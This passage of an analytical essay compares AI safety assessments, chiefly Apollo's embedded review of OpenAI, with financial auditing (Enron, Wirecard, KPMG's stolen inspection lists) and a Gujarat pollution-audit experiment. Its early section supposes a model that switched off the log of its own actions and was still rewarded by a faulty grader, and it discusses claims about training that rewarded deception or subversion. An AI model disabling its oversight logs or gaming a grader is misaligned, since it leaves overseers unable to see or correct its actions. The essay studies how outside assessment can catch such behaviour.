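OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to Apollo (quoted by Mowshowitz). This is better than an unlimited right to redact, because Apollo would have grounds to refuse if OpenAI wanted to delete the sentence "training rewarded deception" only to avoid embarrassment. But the word "simply" lets OpenAI request a redaction of an unfavorable finding when it also has another reason. It usually will have one, which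 may be sincere, because almost any serious finding about training also involves confidential methods.

The rule is stricter for conversations with employees. Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI provides a company attestation, a formal statement that the finding is true. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

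Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that, for two weeks, a faulty grading program gave a model full marks for tasks the model had finished after switching off the log of its own actions. If this is true, it counts against the claim that training did not incentivize subversion. Apollo cannot publish the allegation on the engineer's word, so it asks OpenAI for an attestation.

If OpenAI attests to the fact, Apollo can publish the finding. OpenAI may still ask Apollo to remove details of how the grader worked or how many tasks were involved, and Apollo can then warn readers that they cannot judge how serious the fault was without those details.

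If OpenAI declines, Apollo can look for the fault itself. It might find the grader's scores in the training records and see that they rose when the log was off. It would then have established the finding without relying on the company's word. OpenAI can request redactions to protect confidential information, but not because the episode looks bad.

In the last case, OpenAI declines and the records for those two weeks lie outside Apollo's agreed access. Apollo can then report that OpenAI refused an attestation relevant to the first claim, and that Apollo's own conclusion is weaker as a result. The reader does not learn about the grader or the log. Narrow access therefore limits what Apollo can publish as well as what it can discover, because Apollo depends more often on OpenAI's consent.

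A refusal does not show whether the engineer was right. An honest company has to refuse if the engineer was mistaken, but it may also refuse in order to keep a true statement secret. If employees make 100 such reports, half of them true, and OpenAI attests to half of the true ones and none of the false ones, it refuses 75 requests, and in 25 of those the employee was right. A refused report then has a one in three chance of being true, compared with one in two before OpenAI answered. The refusal is still useful to a reader who would otherwise have heard nothing, but it would be much more useful if the company had to say whether it was refusing because the statement was wrong or because it was secret.

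There are decent arguments for the attestation rule. Employees misremember, and they may know only part of a project. Even an official reply can be mistaken, as in 2025, when Anthropic corrected its first answer about training after METR asked for details. An attestation at least makes the company responsible for the statement, so it cannot later blame an employee's confusion. But the disclosure terms that Mowshowitz quotes mention no penalty for a false attestation, and without one the company risks mainly its reputation.

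### Whom assessors may talk to

The engineer must talk to Apollo before any of this can happen. OpenAI keeps a list of employees it has approved in advance for such conversations. If someone not on the list approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, NPR reported. An employee therefore cannot use this channel to raise a worry without OpenAI's knowledge.

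Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors really seemed able to talk to employees. Von Arx said employees matter because "they tell you what you're missing." None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack, the messaging service where staff discuss their work. An assessor can check what the company has written down, but may need to talk to employees to learn that a document is out of date or that a second experiment exists.

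OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, and can use the attestation process to get official statements about things they have learned informally. It added that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, described the access as deep and said it covers some of the most sensitive tools and models that the company's researchers use.

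Employees also had a recent reason to be cautious. On October 1, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. In an open letter on October 8, they denied mishandling sensitive information and wrote that the company's communications about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They addressed the letter to several of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee, which now hears assessors' complaints. On October 9, OpenAI said the three had committed a "significant breach of trust" and had not been fired for raising safety concerns.

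Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right, since neither side has published the information at issue, but the effect on assessments is much the same either way. Even if OpenAI was entirely justified, a cautious employee who saw three colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outsiders may not know exactly what is allowed, and will probably say less to an assessor. That lowers *d*, the chance that the assessor finds a problem. OpenAI could reduce this effect by giving staff clear written permission that specifies what they may tell assessors. The list of approved employees partly does this for the people on it.

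Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack, so he knew how such work is done. He responded to the November announcement by calling Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" and accusing the company of quietly retreating from it. OpenAI had just fired him, so he is not a neutral witness, but the assessors agree with him about the access, if not about the motive. Transluce said in its announcement that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz also thought the program fell short of the pledge, though he was glad OpenAI had created it without being forced to.

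### The dispute over Apollo's scope

In early December, less than a month after the announcement, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, publicly complained that OpenAI was treating the whole assessment as covering only "one part of one model's training." *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a mischaracterization of the initial access the company had intended to give. Chen was disappointed at what he called an "attempt to influence decision making while discussions are still on-going".

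OpenAI's November announcement partly supports both Chen and Meinke. It listed what Apollo would receive "for the first stage", so Chen can fairly say that early access was never meant to cover everything. But the list included selected public and unreleased models, monitoring systems and records of flagged behavior. Access to one part of one model's training would be much less than that. If Meinke's description is accurate, OpenAI has narrowed what it announced, even if it plans to widen access later.

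Nightingale made a similar comparison in a memo. It judged that the access was less than the announcement had promised and insufficient to assess the claims Apollo had agreed to test. The claim that "training did not incentivize subversion" covers all of training. Apollo could refute it by finding one stretch that did, but could not honestly confirm it with access to only one part of one model's training. It would have even less evidence for assessing the claim about internal use.

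The pilot matters a good deal to OpenAI, which has argued against government-led oversight because it says the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate the most advanced models. It has offered third parties such as Apollo as the alternative. When Axios asked about Apollo's complaint, Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, answered that OpenAI had "walked the walk" on safety, which does not address how much of the training Apollo may see.

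### Whether meta-transparency worked

Meta-transparency partly worked here. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) notes that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Readers therefore knew early on not to expect employee-like access, and they learned of a possible further cut in access while the work was still under way. If the contract had barred Apollo from discussing its conditions, they might not have learned any of this until a report appeared, if at all.

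In the first example from the earlier model, a clean report from a good assessor lowered the chance of a problem from 20% to 6.5%. If Apollo's access is so narrow that it would detect only 10% of problems instead of 80%, the correct figure is 18.5%. Apollo's warning keeps readers from wrongly relying on the 6.5% figure, but it doesn't reduce the risk itself or replace the evidence Apollo would have found with better access.

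The warning may also put pressure on OpenAI. Once Apollo has complained, keeping the scope narrow hurts OpenAI's reputation, and Chen's reply suggests that the company felt this. But Apollo and OpenAI are negotiating, and each may describe its position in the way that helps it most. An assessor who wants to be invited back might also use its right to speak only in extreme cases, and its silence in milder ones would then look like satisfaction. Apollo's willingness to complain so early counts in its favor.

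The right could not settle the facts. Readers have Meinke's account and Chen's, and an announcement that refers to "selected" models without naming them. If the two sides had published the agreed scope in more detail at the start, such as the number of models, the stages of training and the date each kind of access would begin, anyone could have compared it with what Apollo received. Such a list need not reveal how OpenAI trains its models.

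## Financial audit opinions

Apollo had to negotiate for the right to tell readers that it had seen too little. Accountants who audit companies listed on US stock exchanges must disclose this when it happens, and public rules govern the wording.

A company's managers write its financial statements, which show what it owns, what it owes and what it earned. An outside accounting firm examines the records behind the statements and publishes an audit opinion, a standardized verdict on them. The firm's working papers, which record its tests and evidence, stay confidential because they contain prices, contracts and customers' names.

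### How an auditor reaches an opinion

Accounting standards are public, so investors know what the auditor is vouching for. Under these standards, for example, a company that receives $12 million in December for a year of software service cannot count it all as December's revenue. METR had no such standards when it assessed how fast Anthropic was improving its models, so it had to choose and defend its own measure.

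The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, allows a clean opinion under *AS 3101* only if the auditor concludes that the accounts as a whole are "presented fairly, in all material respects". An error is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, so accounts with a clean opinion can still contain many small errors. Auditors often start from about 5% of pre-tax profit, so at a company that earned $40 million before tax they would look for errors of $2 million or more. They also consider the kind of error, since a much smaller one matters if it turns a loss into a profit.

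Nobody can check every transaction of a large company, so auditors test samples. If 5% of the invoices are wrong, a random sample of 60 will miss all the bad ones only about 4.6% of the time (0.95^60). Sampling therefore catches widespread carelessness fairly reliably. It detects fraud much less reliably, because a manager who invents a sale can also forge the invoice and the delivery note.

Auditors look for evidence that the company does not control. To check a bank balance, they write to the bank and have it reply directly to them, so that nobody at the company can alter the answer. A copy supplied by the company is much less useful.

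At the end, the auditor gives one of four opinions.

| Opinion | What the auditor states | Usual reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair in all material respects | Enough evidence and no material error |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a specified matter | A material error or gap in the evidence that affects a limited part of the accounts |
| Adverse | The accounts are not fair | Errors that make the accounts as a whole misleading |
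| Disclaimer | The auditor gives no opinion | Too little evidence to form one |

### When the auditor cannot see enough

PCAOB's *AS 3105* covers audits in which the auditor's access is limited. Suppose a food company reports a profit of $40 million, and its auditor treats errors above $2 million as material. The company values its stake in a foreign fishing business at $30 million and counts $6 million of that business's earnings in its own profit. The fishing business has no audited accounts and will not open its books, and the auditor finds no other way to check the figures.

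The auditor cannot give an unqualified opinion, because the unchecked $6 million is three times the material amount. But the doubt affects only a few lines of the accounts, so the auditor can still judge the rest and give a qualified opinion. The opinion states that the accounts are fair except for any adjustments the auditor might have found necessary if it had examined the evidence. The next paragraph of the audit report explains what the auditor could not check and gives the amounts. An investor can then see that without the fishing business the profit would be $34 million. Readers of METR's November assessment could not adjust its conclusions in this way.

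The auditor must not write "except for the limitation on the scope of our audit", because the exception would then describe the auditor's difficulties, and investors need to know which figures might be wrong. The auditor must also explain the limitation in its own report rather than leave the company to explain it in a note to the accounts.

Suppose the food company's managers forbid the auditor to contact the banks that hold most of its cash. When a client imposes a significant restriction like this, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion. The auditor must give its reasons but should not list the tests it completed, because a long list could distract readers from the disclaimer. It is also not allowed to vouch for selected items.

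In a third version, the auditor gets access to the fishing business's books, finds that the stake is worth only $5 million, and cannot persuade the managers to correct the accounts. It must then give a qualified or adverse opinion. It cannot issue a disclaimer, which is for auditors who lack evidence, because it has found evidence of an error.

If Apollo's access at OpenAI is as narrow as it complained, these rules would ordinarily require Apollo to disclaim an opinion. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, generally does not accept accounts that carry a disclaimer or a qualification over missing evidence, so a listed company that restricts its auditor may be unable to file valid accounts.

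### What stands behind the signature

The most obvious weakness in the system is that the company pays its own auditor. An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat tested a different way of paying them. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a committee of independent directors has had to choose and supervise the auditor of a listed US company, so the managers who wrote the accounts no longer choose who checks them. Auditors may not own the client's shares or sell it most kinds of consulting. The partner in charge must hand over after five years. If a member of the audit team takes a senior finance job at the client, the firm generally cannot audit that client for a year.

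Accountants need a license from a state board, and a firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a public company. Either can lose the right to practice. Investors can also sue the auditor. Those who bought shares in a public offering do not have to prove intent to deceive, and the auditor's main defense is to show that it investigated reasonably. Those who bought later on the open market have to show that the auditor knew of the deception or was reckless.

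When an auditor resigns or is dismissed, the company has four business days to announce the change. It must describe any disagreements with the auditor over the previous two years and publish a letter in which the former auditor states whether it agrees with this account. By contrast, AI companies could leave METR's early 2026 pilot without announcing it.

The PCAOB also inspects working papers, which investors cannot read. It makes annual visits to firms with more than 100 public clients and visits smaller ones at least every three years. The law requires it to publish a report on each firm it inspects.

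### What the inspections find

The most widely used result is the share of inspected audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the rates that the PCAOB published in August 2026 for the six largest firms.

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
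| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The Big Four accounting firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market by value. Their combined fault rate fell from 20% to 8% in a year. Other auditors did far worse. According to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026), inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they selected in 2025.

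These rates do not describe all audits. In *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026), the PCAOB says it chose 48 of the 64 PwC audits it inspected because they seemed risky and only 12 at random, and that it reviewed only part of each. A deficiency also does not mean that the client's accounts were wrong. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), a defense of the profession by its trade group, points out that only one of the 312 audits inspected at the six firms in 2025 led to a restatement, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published.

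The low number of restatements is weak evidence that the other 311 sets of accounts were sound, because the PCAOB often cannot tell whether accounts are right. Its inspectors see the auditor's file and the company's public disclosures but do not have direct access to the company's books. If a fraud has fooled the auditor completely, the file may contain no sign of it.

The PCAOB's own reports also omit the names of clients whose audits were deficient, so investors cannot tell whether a company they own shares in had a bad audit. The law also bars the PCAOB from publishing criticisms of an audit firm's quality control unless the firm fails to fix the problem within 12 months. In a 2026 notice, the PCAOB said it had published such criticisms of one firm after the deadline passed.

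*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, asks whether the PCAOB has become more lenient. It estimates that chance alone would produce the Big Four's improvement 1 time in 14,000. It notes that the PCAOB dated the Deloitte and KPMG reports May 21 but EY's July 22, although all four firms' reports had the same date the year before. Firms can challenge a draft report before the board and then ask the SEC to review the final one. The post suggests that someone removed findings during this process, but describes this as speculation.

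The post starts its trend in 2022, which makes the 2025 results look stranger than they are, though the suspicion is reasonable. The Big Four's rate was only 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), and Deloitte's was 4%. The PCAOB also warns that the mix of audits it inspects changes from year to year, which the calculation of odds does not account for. EY attributes its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Outsiders cannot settle the question because the law keeps the draft reports and the firms' objections confidential. Congress could probably obtain them, and companies can ask their own auditors what changed.

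### The PCAOB in 2026

The House of Representatives voted in 2025 to abolish the PCAOB in a large budget bill, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. It cut the 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362 million, and the chair's pay by 52%, CFO Dive reported. The board approved a further cut for 2027, to $350 million, which still needs the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

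The PCAOB has also disciplined fewer auditors. It brought 37 cases against auditors in 2025, down from 51 the year before, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). In June 2026 the board proposed dropping a rule that requires the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

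A board member explained in a *Statement on the Proposed 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* that the board also intends to focus inspections more on firms' quality control systems. A good argument for this is that a faulty system can spoil many audits at once. But quality control findings are the ones the law keeps secret for at least a year. Unless Congress changes that rule, the shift could give inspectors more information about the firms and investors less.

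### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Congress created the PCAOB because of Enron, an energy trading company that hid debts and losses in partnerships, some of them run by its finance chief. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, gave the accounts clean opinions year after year.

In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. In February 2001, Andersen partners met to discuss whether to keep Enron as a client. According to an email that congressional investigators later released, they worried about Enron's accounting and also thought its fees could reach $100 million a year. They kept the client. Carl Bass, an in-house specialist at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's accounting. In March, after Enron complained, Andersen removed him from Enron matters.

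Andersen's independence from Enron failed first, and then the check on Andersen failed too. Before 2002, the large audit firms reviewed one another. Deloitte reviewed Andersen and passed its quality controls in a report that appeared about a month after Enron went bankrupt.

People outside the audit exposed the fraud. In 2001, investors who had bet against the shares and journalists at Fortune and The Wall Street Journal questioned Enron's accounts. An Enron vice president, Sherron Watkins, warned the chief executive in August. In October, Enron announced a large loss and the SEC began to ask questions. Andersen staff then shredded Enron papers for about two weeks, destroying records that could have shown what the auditors knew.

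A jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice in June 2002, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then almost nothing remained of the firm.

Few penalties could frighten auditors more than being put out of business, but the authorities cannot easily use that penalty again. Only four large audit firms were left when prosecutors investigated KPMG over illegal tax shelters in 2005. The prosecutors settled for $456 million without taking the firm to trial, and many observers thought they feared losing another auditor. Even fewer organizations can assess frontier AI, so a regulator might be just as reluctant to close one of them.

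### Wirecard and EY

Wirecard, a German payments company, reported large profits from Asia and the Middle East, where partner companies supposedly processed payments on its behalf. A trustee was said to hold much of the money in Asian bank accounts. EY gave Wirecard's accounts unqualified opinions for about a decade. In June 2020 Wirecard admitted that €1.9 billion of this cash probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency three days later.

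At Wirecard, the third-party evidence failed. The Financial Times reported that for three years EY did not ask a Singapore bank directly about accounts that supposedly held large sums, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. EY described the affair as an elaborate fraud designed to deceive auditors. That description is fair but incomplete, because auditors write directly to banks to guard against the risk that a client may forge its documents.

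The Financial Times had been publishing doubts about Wirecard for years. In 2019 it reported, based on an internal spreadsheet, that three partner companies had supplied about half of Wirecard's revenue in 2016 and 95% of its earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. The German financial regulator at first took the company's side, banning bets against the shares for two months and filing a criminal complaint against the newspaper's journalists.

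Wirecard's supervisory board then hired KPMG's German firm to investigate. In its *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020), KPMG said it could not say whether the disputed revenue from 2016 to 2018 existed. It had received no bank statements or bank confirmations for the trustee's accounts in those years. Wirecard delivered some documents months late and repeatedly postponed interviews. Almost everything it supplied was an electronic copy that KPMG could not authenticate. The partner companies did not cooperate fully.

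KPMG did not issue an audit opinion, but its conclusion was very close to a disclaimer. Wirecard presented it as good news. The day after the report's date, the company announced in *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) that investigators had identified no incriminating evidence of balance sheet forgery. Wirecard left out the main finding, that KPMG had been unable to check. Five days later, in *Key aspects of the KPMG report on the independent special review* (2020), it added that the disputed revenue had been verified to the standard of an annual audit.

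Wirecard had a point about the different standards. KPMG's investigators tried to trace each chain of payments to its origin, which an annual audit does not normally do. They found the partners' statements and balance confirmations insufficient because these covered only one link in the chain. PYMNTS, citing the Financial Times, reported that EY warned Wirecard that KPMG's findings lacked context and could mislead readers. Readers who gave EY's clean opinions more weight than KPMG's inability to verify the revenue soon turned out to be badly wrong.

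In June, two Philippine banks that supposedly held the money said the documents were fake, and EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts. The journalists had raised the suspicion and KPMG had shown the evidence was missing, but the banks' direct answers settled the matter.

EY's penalty was modest. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined the firm €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest clients for two years. At the time of the Wirecard audits, German law also capped a negligent auditor's liability at €4 million for the audit of a listed company. Parliament raised the cap after the scandal.

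### How KPMG obtained the inspection lists

A few years earlier, staff at KPMG's US firm had cheated the inspectors. In 2014 the PCAOB reported deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it had inspected. To improve its results, KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had worked on the PCAOB team that inspected it. According to *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an SEC order whose facts KPMG admitted, Sweet brought the confidential list of audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect in 2015. By Sweet's account, a senior partner advised him to remember who paid him.

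A second former inspector, Cynthia Holder, joined KPMG that August. In March 2016 Jeffrey Wada, an inspector still at the PCAOB who was angry about missing a promotion, read Holder the names of 13 clients on the new list. KPMG had already published its opinions on these companies, but its staff could still edit the working papers because auditing rules allowed 45 days to assemble the final file. Senior staff reviewed the papers for seven banks on the list, suggested changes, and told colleagues the review was routine.

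The inspectors then found no fault with KPMG's audits of the banks' general provisions for bad loans, which had often drawn criticism in earlier years. They marked two of the audits as examples of good work. After the scheme came to light, the PCAOB inspected the audits of ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in the work on loan provisions in six of them. The two groups of banks may have differed in other ways, but the contrast suggests that advance warning made a great difference.

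The PCAOB's inspections relied on surprise, and the PCAOB did not discover for itself that this safeguard had failed. In February 2017 Sweet warned a KPMG partner about a coming inspection, and the partner suspected that the firm had confidential information. Her concern reached KPMG's management, which reported it to the PCAOB. If Sweet had been more careful, the improvement in KPMG's inspection results might have been mistaken for better auditing.

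KPMG agreed to pay $50 million to settle with the SEC, according to the agency's announcement, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The settlement also covered cheating on internal training exams, in which some auditors had changed the pass mark and passed with fewer than a quarter of the answers right. In 2023, after a ruling in another case, the government conceded that it had not proved the inspection plans were "property", as its fraud charges against individuals required, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. A judge then threw out the convictions, including those of three people who had pleaded guilty, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out*.

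KPMG now locks its electronic working papers within two business days. AI assessors can rarely surprise the companies they assess. An assessor that must ask the company for each additional record, as Transluce must at OpenAI, reveals what it is about to examine.

### Errors the public never sees

Defenders of auditing object that such scandals are a biased sample. When an audit works, the auditor finds an error, the company corrects it before publication, and outsiders see only a clean opinion. Keeping the finding private does not misinform readers, as it did in the earlier model, because the correction makes the clean opinion true. Auditors can insist on corrections because a listed company needs their signature. METR and Apollo have less power over AI companies, which can usually release a model whatever the assessors conclude.

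There is good evidence that auditors correct accounts. *Does Auditing Reduce Bias in Financial Reporting?* (Kinney and Martin, 1994) reviewed nine datasets covering more than 1,500 audits. The auditors' corrections mostly lowered reported profits and assets, as one would expect if managers tend to exaggerate and auditors restrain them. Such data cannot show how many errors the auditors missed.

Deterrence is harder to measure, because it consists of frauds that nobody attempted. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, studied foreign companies listed in the United States, comparing those whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors were in countries that did not let its inspectors in. Auditors who could be inspected gave more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in financial controls. Their clients' profits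 also showed fewer signs of manipulation. The result suggests that auditors work harder when inspectors can read their files, although countries that exclude inspectors may differ in other ways.

Auditors have a weaker record on fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied known frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, and found that auditors had revealed only about one in ten. Employees and journalists each revealed more. In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), the same researchers used Andersen's collapse to estimate how much fraud stays hidden. Andersen's former clients had to hire new auditors and faced unusual scrutiny, which exposed frauds that would normally have stayed secret. The researchers estimated that only a third of frauds come to light in normal times, and that about 10% of large listed US companies commit securities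 fraud in a given year. A clean opinion is therefore much better evidence against honest mistakes and mild exaggeration than against fraud by the people who supply the auditor's documents.

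## The Gujarat experiment on who selects and pays auditors

Enron and Wirecard both paid the auditors who approved their accounts, but two scandals can't show how much the payment mattered. An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat provides better evidence. In 2009 and 2010, researchers and the state's pollution regulator stopped about half of a group of factories from choosing and paying their own auditors, and let the rest continue to do both. They then sent a second team to remeasure the pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

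### How factories bought their audits

Gujarat's audits began with a 1995 lawsuit by farmers over factory waste in an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. The Gujarat High Court then ordered yearly audits of highly polluting factories. An audit firm visited each plant in three seasons of the year, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The board could close plants that broke pollution limits or cut off their electricity.

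Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The scheme had safeguards much like those in financial auditing. Audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could bar auditors who filed false reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. At such low prices, many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements they reported.

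Near the end of the experiment, the researchers sent the second team to a sample of these plants without warning the auditors. One of the pollutants was particulate matter, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, which has a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors had reported that 93% of the plants were within the limit, and that 73% were in the band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit. The second team found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% above the limit.

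The second team did not find the auditors' cluster of readings just below the limit, which suggests that the cluster came from false reporting. Real readings can cluster there if plants spend only enough on filters to comply, or if a regulator under industry's influence sets the limit where most plants already are, but then the second team would have found the cluster too. It also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Some auditors seem to have invented readings even for plants that would have passed, perhaps because writing down a passing number is cheaper than taking a proper sample.

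Auditors arranged their visits in advance, so some plants may have run their filters properly for the day. That could explain part of the gap between the two sets of readings, but not why the gap shrank so much when the researchers changed the auditors' incentives.

### What the researchers changed

The study covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. Researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to the reformed system and left the other 240 in the ordinary one.

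In the reformed system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a plant could not refuse its auditor. They paid the auditors from a central pool at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. In "backchecks", staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, testing for the same pollutants at the same points in the plant, usually about ten days later. Auditors knew the odds of a backcheck but not which plants the colleges would visit.

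In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. They ranked auditors by how far their readings differed from the backchecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee stayed at 45,000.

### Effects on reports and emissions

Under the ordinary system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of all readings as within the limit. The reform cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 16 to 31 points.

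These results can be used to estimate *dr*, the chance in the earlier model that an assessor both finds a real problem and reports it. Readers of AI assessments can only guess at this quantity. The table gives rough values for Gujarat, calculated from the averages that Duflo and colleagues published, assuming that auditors never reported a clean reading as a violation.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
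|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Share of real violations that auditors reported (*dr*) | 35% | 86% |
| Chance of a violation when the auditor reported none | 34% | 8% |

Under the ordinary system, 44% of readings were actually over the limit, and a passing report lowered the chance of a violation only to 34%. The regulator was right to treat such reports as nearly useless. After the reform, a passing report lowered the chance from 38% to about 8%.

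The improvement came from changes in how firms reported, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones. In 2010, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once. Within the same firm, readings were 18 percentage points less likely to pass at plants in the reformed system. Some false reporting remained. For particulate matter, auditors in the reformed system reported 39% of plants in the narrow band below the limit, while backchecks found 14% there.

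Factories in the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) For one common measure of organic waste in water, that would be a difference of about 43 milligrams per liter, which is more than the legal limit of 30.

This estimate is much less certain than the one for false reports. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.4 standard deviations. The estimate also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system, and it fell to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings. The reduction was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*,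 a case study from the research network behind the experiment, gives the reduction as 28%, which sounds more precise than the evidence allows.

The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the cuts in pollution came from the worst polluters. More accurate reports probably changed behavior only where the regulator was likely to impose severe penalties. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of those against plants less than one and a half times over.

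### Which part of the reform mattered

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and backchecks together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. They had too few plants to test each part alone, and they argued that some parts would not work alone. An auditor with a higher fee and no backchecks could keep the money and still invent the readings. With backchecks but no random assignment, a lenient auditor would still attract more clients.

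The bonus began a year after the other reforms, which gives some evidence of its separate effect. In the reformed system, reported pollution fell during the first year as plants cleaned up, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the bonus began. It did not jump in the ordinary system. Real pollution was probably not rising, so auditors likely became more honest. But the researchers did not assign the bonus at random, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump.

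Evidence from Italy helps isolate the effect of who chooses the auditor. Italian mayors used to pick the auditors who checked their towns' budgets. In 2011 the national government replaced this with a random draw, which each town adopted when its auditor's term ended. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns that switched early with towns that had not yet switched. The share of auditors who lived in the town they audited fell from 31% to under 1%. Towns increased their debt repayments by 9% and their budget surpluses by 8%, mainly by collecting more property tax.

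Italy had no equivalent of Gujarat's backchecks or bonus, so independent selection seems to help even without them. But the study measured the towns' finances, not the accuracy of the audits. The effects were largest where mayors had been most likely to influence their auditors. Vannutelli also found larger effects with more expert auditors, which suggests that choosing auditors at random can remove bias but also lose useful knowledge. The reform was partly reversed in 2019, when large towns regained the right to choose the head of their audit committees.

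### What Gujarat kept

The pollution board's leaders approved random assignment, fixed fees and backchecks in 2012, and the High Court consented in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plants nor the board's officials can choose them. The plants still pay the auditors, but at a fixed rate. A notice in Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) shows that the board was still assigning auditors at random that year.

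But as of 2019, the board had not started the backchecks. 3ie reports that officials read through the audit reports instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. A former official said the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions and left the rest for later. 3ie suggests that the board may have lacked staff or money, or that existing auditors may have influenced it. Without backchecks, the board also can't pay auditors for accuracy, because it has nothing to compare their readings with.

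India's national audit office (CAG) later reviewed 26 audit reports from 2017 to 2019 in *Other important issues*, a chapter of its 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat. Some of the auditors' air readings did not match those from the board's own inspections or the plants' automatic monitors. CAG did not publish the size or direction of the mismatches, so they may be honest differences between measurements taken on different days. They are still what one would expect if auditors had little fear that someone would repeat their measurements. CAG also criticized the board for keeping the audit reports from the public.

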